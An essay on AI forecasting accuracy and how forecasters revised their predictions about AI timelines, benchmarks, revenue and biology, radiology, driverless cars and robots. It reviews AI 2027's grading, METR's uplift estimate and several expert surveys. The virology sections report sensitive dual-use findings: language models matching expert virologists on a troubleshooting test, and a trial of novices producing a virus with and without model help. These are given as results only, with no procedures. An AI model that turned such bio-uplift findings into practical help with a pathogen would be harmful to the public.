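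The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts actual progress on the scenario's measurable predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace. That figure is an average across categories; averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those are about computing power. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the $18 billion forecast.

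An error in the group's original graph of METR's time horizons made progress look slower than forecast when it was on schedule. Progress was running at 0.66 times the forecast speed relative to the trajectory in the graph, but at 1.04 times relative to the trajectory the group's model implied.

In April 2026 the two forecasters moved their dates earlier again, this time mostly because of evidence. New models had stayed on the fast trend in METR's measurements, and they shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months in one case and 4.5 in the other. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for full coding automation from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change is hard to classify because it rests on an impression and nobody can measure the parameter.

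Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, then rebuilt the model around "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo assumed that uplift is currently 2, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation arrives at an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts full automation in the spring of 2028.

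The five-month doubling time is the weak point in the forecast. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, doubling about every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo raised it to five, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. With three and a half months, the same calculation gives autumn 2027. The group's dates ended up only slightly earlier than before.

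### The November 2026 jump

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Their August model gave a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

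They responded by moving their forecasts much earlier. In August, Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on a company having a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning AI so good that the company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. In November, all the forecasters in the group expected it in 2027, assuming no one deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

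The surprise came in the quantity that the December 2025 correction had lowered. *AI 2027* predicted that the same speed-up would arrive about five months later than METR's estimate implies, so on this point the uncorrected scenario was closer than the corrected model. I wouldn't call the correction foolish, because the trial and the group's lower estimates of early uplift were real evidence at the time. But that evidence was about the tools of early 2025, and the forecast was about those of late 2026.

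The November revision does not seem too large when compared with the group's published model, which contains a conditional forecast for every possible result. When the group kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. "Some time in 2027" is therefore more cautious than the group's own model. That caution seems right, because a result with a 4% chance under the model is also a reason to doubt the model.

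It is also a reason to doubt the measurement. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3. If AI accounts for the same share, the low end gives about 1.2, which would be much less surprising. The group calls METR's report its largest source of evidence, so correcting that estimate would move the dates back some way. The November revision still wouldn't be a mistake if it allowed for this possibility.

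### Small steps and sudden news

Moves like this seem unwise, judging by research on forecasting. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, examined more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. Less accurate forecasters tended to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

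The link between small updates and accuracy may not be causal. People who updated in small increments did better because their first forecasts were better, and someone who starts near the right answer needs to change their forecast less. Frequent updaters looked at more information and improved over time. Geopolitical questions also tend to produce a steady flow of modest news, such as another week without a ceasefire, which usually calls for only a small update.

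In the worked example at the start, one striking result should take a forecaster from 20% to 67%. A careful forecaster who moved only five points a month would take about ten months to get there, and the excess Brier score would average about 0.08 over that time. That is three times the excess from not updating at all on the second result in that example. On minor news, the same habit adds almost nothing to the score. It also protects against the overreaction to weak clues that Augenblick and colleagues found in their card experiment, but it worsens the underreaction to strong ones.

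Superforecasters revised their forecasts a long way on the 2022 tournament's benchmark questions and still ended too low. Other forecasters can safely copy how often the accurate forecasters revised. Kokotajlo and Lifland planned to revise every quarter, and in August they moved their dates only slightly. In November they based the size of their revision on the news.

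## Whether updates reached the right fields

A forecaster can update by the right amount but in the wrong field. Some people expected deep learning to do for RNA what AlphaFold had done for proteins, and so far it hasn't. Others saw little connection between AI's gold medal at the math olympiad and research mathematics, but AI solved a Millennium problem 14 months later. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 predicted roughly how many tasks AI would master, but the order they predicted only weakly matched the actual order.

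A survey asked the same people to forecast several subjects for 2025, which is one way to see how widely they apply a lesson. A surprise occurred while the survey was still open.

### The forecasts for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people for the website AI Digest between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The model raised the record on the FrontierMath benchmark from 2% to about 24%.

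The respondents differed from typical AI researchers. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, while the researchers surveyed in 2023 had said 2047. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such intelligence would lead to something like human extinction.

They forecast the best scores at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks, along with two measures of AI's place in the world. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. Cybench has 40 problems from hacking competitions. OSWorld has everyday computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document.

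| Question | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
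| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The overall median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath looks like the best in the table, but it combines two less accurate sets of forecasts that happened to average out almost exactly to the result. The median before o3's announcement was about 30 points too low, and o3 exceeded it before the end of 2024. The median after the announcement was about 10 points too high. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the people on the survey's leaderboard predicted before the announcement and 275 after it.

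People who had seen the surprise did much better than people who hadn't, though they slightly overshot. Part of the overshoot came from starting at 24%, which was OpenAI's figure. Epoch AI's measurements decided the outcome, and they put o3 at 18.7% at most. On that scale the gain over the year was 22 points, against the 27 or so that the later respondents had expected. Epoch AI's own analyst did worse, writing in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50%. The analyst later admitted to updating too much on o3. The respondents before and after the surprise were different people, so the comparison can't show how any one person revised.

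Inaccurate starting figures help explain some of the other errors too. Respondents read that the Cybench record was 35%, but the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1, and the organisers didn't know. Adding the expected 27-point gain to 45% gives 72%, which halves the error. The revenue figure was also out of date, because the OpenAI part came from August. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 nearer $6.4 billion. The 3.4-fold growth that respondents expected would have taken that to about $22 billion. This correction still leaves well over half of the error, because revenue actually grew nearly fivefold.

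### What the respondents had learned

Respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges did contain it, which is almost perfect calibration. For revenue the figure was 58%.

This is consistent with forecasters learning within a field. The respondents followed AI closely, could extrapolate from published scores, and had recently seen reasoning models improve sharply. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 and those who expected it later did not differ significantly in their accuracy on benchmarks. However, five related tests over one year are a small sample, and OSWorld is a poor measure because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July.

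Outside the benchmarks, the forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, so they weren't simply expecting too much of AI everywhere. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, guessed too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too low on revenue. She noted in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that this is the reverse of the usual complaint that forecasters underrate test scores and overrate practical use.

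Respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the weapons question because OpenAI had rewritten its rating system the month before. Without that question, the score improves to 0.14. Most of the error therefore came from the weapons forecast, and whether to count it is a judgement call.

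The good benchmark forecasts don't show that experts in general had learned the same lesson. Late in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 14% meant about two solved and 33% meant five. That makes the miss look smaller, but scores on a test that short can jump, which is a reason to give high scores more probability.

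### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

The survey's 2026 edition closed on 25 January 2026 and covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up its own development. Its outcomes depend on where things stand at the end of December, but Cotra published her own forecasts in January and scored some of them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

She had raised her revenue forecast, but by less than she meant to. She predicted revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies in December 2026 and described this as roughly a fivefold rise, like the one in 2025. It is a 3.6-fold rise, and a fivefold rise would have been about $150 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion by July.

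Her other predictions are more useful here because they cover five fields. In each, she named one task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance.

| Field | Task at 80% | By mid-August | Task at 20% | By mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |
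| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | No |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | No |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film with two characters | Nearly | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | No |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | No |

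If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should have reached about four milestones on her easier list and one on her harder list by the end of the year. It had reached roughly that many by August. Cotra estimates that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead, the two games categories a little ahead, and video and logistics about on schedule.

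Applying the same adjustment to all of Cotra's forecasts, to account for AI progressing faster than she expected, would have made her mathematics forecast more accurate and her party forecast less accurate. Two AI models did much of the checking, and they gave different answers about the birthday party. One answered that somebody had probably done it without publicising it, but Cotra accepted the other's answer that this was doubtful.

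### Virology on paper

Biology produced two surprises in opposite directions within about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports when 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters expected language models to reach various abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, then found that o3 had already done it by April 2025.

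Forecasters failed to apply what results on other tests had shown for years. In early 2023 GPT-4 had already come close to the estimated expert score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and a written virology test is more like MMLU than like laboratory work. Respondents to the AI Digest survey made a similar mistake in their 30% forecast for weapons. According to Epoch AI, many of them argued that a model was unlikely to invent a truly new threat, which was reasonable. But OpenAI's definition also covered giving useful help to people with basic training, and they wrongly expected that models would not manage that either.

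The median expert had also given a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. That rose to 1.5% if a model matched the top virologists. A single person could consistently give both forecasts only if they thought a model had at most a 20% chance of matching the virologists, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

So once o3 had passed the test, the forecast should have gone up about fivefold. A survey some months later suggests that it didn't. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the chance of such an outbreak in 2028. Their median was again 0.3%, although the definition was slightly wider, also counting outbreaks that cost $1 trillion.

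The two groups weren't the same people, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to do what they had said they would. Some of the later group may have counted on safeguards, which the earlier experts thought would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. Others may not have heard about o3, or may have decided later that the test mattered less than it had seemed.

### Virology at the bench

The forecasters had some reason to doubt the test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, with no instructions beyond the goal. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the best language models of the time. The main measure was how many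 completed three tasks that model making a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), and five of the 76 without (6.6%). Parry and colleagues had collected predictions beforehand.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
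| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters were clearly wrong about the success rate. If the true rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people with language models would have succeeded, but the whole trial had only nine successes. The forecasters may have been less wrong about how much the models helped. They expected the models to slightly more than double the success rate, which is within the trial's 95% range for that ratio, 0.24 to 2.62. The range is wide because so few people succeeded. The models did seem to help with smaller steps. People who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

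The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. By contrast, on biology tasks done entirely at a computer, language models let people with little training perform at or above expert level, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026).

Within about a year, forecasters in the same field underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how well people using AI would do laboratory work. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts for the laboratory trial. They expected nearly a third of beginners to succeed with only the internet, perhaps because steps they do every week no longer look hard to them.

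Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change is reasonable because the trial tested only one of many steps that could lead to an outbreak. Their new forecasts for the laboratory task are harder to defend. For a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, the median was 7%, and half of the forecasters were between 6% and 7.5%. For 2030, the median was 11%. Even with no change in the models, four successes out of 77 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%, so the forecasters probably agreed so closely because they had all just seen the same result. The 11% forecast also allows for little progress in five years. These forecasters may have overcorrected after expecting too much of the 2025 models.

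### Radiologists

Radiology is the usual example of a lesson applied too widely. At a 2016 conference on the economics of machine learning, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though MRI Questions' *Is the Singularity Near?* quotes him adding that it might take ten.

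Hinton did not point to a particular system in that remark. He reasoned that a program would get far more experience than any doctor. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls no objection from the other researchers on stage, and says the argument seemed compelling because success with images had set off the deep-learning boom. The University of Toronto recounts that Hinton later referred, in a medical journal, to a 2017 Stanford study in which a neural network identified cancerous skin lesions as accurately as dermatologists. That study came after the forecast and so can't have caused it, but the forecast does rest on a general success with images.

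Ten years later, his forecast about accuracy looks better than his advice about training. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, reports that AI programs have beaten radiologists on benchmark tests since 2017 and that US regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models. But American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, then 1,241 in 2026, of which they filled 97.6%. Radiologists' average pay reached $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015.

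Part of the reason is that the programs are less good than their test scores suggest. They can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy in a hospital other than the ones that supplied their training data, and only 48% of radiologists use AI, by Works in Progress' figures. The other part is that radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images. Even if a program did all of that accurately, and the rest of the work grew in line with the number of scans, each radiologist could handle only about 1.6 times as many scans. A 56% rise in scans would then keep every radiologist employed, and demand has been climbing as the population ages. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) also cites doctors' fear of lawsuits.

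Keith Dreyer, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, made a better forecast that same November. He told his profession's annual meeting that AI would strengthen radiology, not make it obsolete (RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016)). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he also knew what radiologists do all day. Hinton has since conceded that he looked too narrowly at image analysis and was wrong about the speed, but he maintains that the direction was right (The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*).

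### Self-driving cars

Promises about self-driving cars from the same years missed their dates by a wider margin. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said in a TED talk that his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need one. In August 2016 Ford announced a fully autonomous car for ride-hailing by 2021, but it shut down its self-driving venture in 2022. In September 2016 John Zimmer, Lyft's president, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years.

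These promises are weak evidence about transfer. Google had started its project in 2009, three years before deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, and the companies pointed to their own test cars, partnerships and investments. They also had a commercial interest in sounding optimistic. Researchers with less at stake expected a longer wait. Those AI Impacts surveyed in 2016, the year of AlphaGo, gave AI an even chance of being able to do a truck driver's job by about 2027.

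Driverless taxis did arrive, at a modest scale. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, gave more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But California barred them from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. A car that is much safer than a person on average can still fail at an unusual road layout that most people would handle easily. Forecasters who took the 2016 promises literally were wrong by many years, but so were those who concluded around 2020 that the technology had failed.

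### Robots

Forecasts for robots show the same tendency in milder form. In the combined answers to both versions of the question, researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry like a shop worker by about 2022 and AI to write good school essays by 2026. Chatbots could write such essays by 2023, about three years early. Scott Alexander judged that nobody had built the laundry robot by then, and the next group of researchers surveyed had put its date at 2027.

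After ChatGPT, researchers mostly kept the lesson to language, and left their expected waits for laundry and Lego almost unchanged.

The AI Digest respondents may have made a bolder leap. Epoch AI reads the survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence as including physical work. On that reading, half of the respondents expected robots to do every manual job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. The AI Futures Project describes the question as covering only cognitive tasks, and nobody can tell which reading respondents had in mind.

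### Can anyone check the answer?

One proposed explanation is that AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can let a model try millions of times and reward the successes. Mathematics with proof-checkers fits this very well. So does Cybench, where solving a problem means finding a hidden piece of text, and where results exceeded the forecast by more than on any other benchmark. Cotra adds that she chose some of her milestones because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Feedback is slower in the laboratory, where a participant might wait days to learn that the cells had died.

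Radiology doesn't fit this explanation well. Image diagnosis has right answers and large labelled collections, and programs learned to pass the tests, but their skill didn't fully carry over to new hospitals. RNA doesn't fit well either, since the CASP organisers can score a predicted shape exactly but there are few known structures to learn from. A checkable answer seems to help only when developers also have plenty of training data that resembles the real task. With that addition, the explanation predicts most of the order seen here. A forecaster could have used it in advance, because AlQuraishi gave much the same rule in 2020.

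### Judging by human difficulty

Another explanation is that people assume that what is hard for them is hard for a machine. This fits the virology test, which was difficult for leading specialists but not for o3. It also fits the Cybench forecasters who wrote that the problems were hard without looking at the trend, and the birthday party that Cotra thought "should be super easy". It would explain why researchers expected a robot to fold laundry, which any adult can do, about four years before AI could write school essays.

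Hinton called reading scans nearly finished as a job for doctors, even though it takes them years to learn, so he wasn't judging by how hard the task is for people. He was judging by its resemblance to things neural networks already did well, and this worked for reading images. His mistake was to treat one task as the whole job. People make the opposite mistake when they dismiss a result because it covers only a small part of what a professional does. Avoiding both mistakes is tedious, because forecasters have to list the tasks in a job, identify those that resemble a solved problem, and forecast the rest separately.

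### Does use lag behind ability?

The third common explanation is that people and institutions take years to adopt what AI can already do. Evidence from radiology supports this, as 48% of radiologists were using AI eight years after the programs started winning on tests. Staffing forecasts support it too. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 32% of the previous year's respondents had expected AI to shrink their organisation's staff within a year, about double the share that then reported cuts. Economists seem to have taken this delay into account. In a survey that ended in February 2026, they gave an average 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but most expected no economic transformation soon (InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026)).

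Revenue is a counterexample. It measures use, and it grew faster than forecasters expected even though their benchmark forecasts were about right. The lag may depend on who has to approve adoption. A programmer can start paying for a coding assistant immediately, while a hospital needs approval from regulators, insurers and its own staff. If so, forecasters should expect quick adoption where individuals buy for themselves and slow adoption where mistakes can be fatal.

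The lag can also end abruptly. According to Second Thoughts, when the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* early in 2026, AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. By November, METR estimated that the contribution was slightly ahead of the scenario's schedule. A forecaster who concluded in February that benchmark gains don't carry over into real research would have seemed right until then.

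The firms in McKinsey's survey also did not lower their expectations after overestimating job cuts. The share expecting AI to shrink their staff in the coming year rose from 32% to 39%. They may be right this time, because the 2026 models can do far more than those of a year earlier, but if they overestimate at last year's rate, only about one in five would see their staff shrink.
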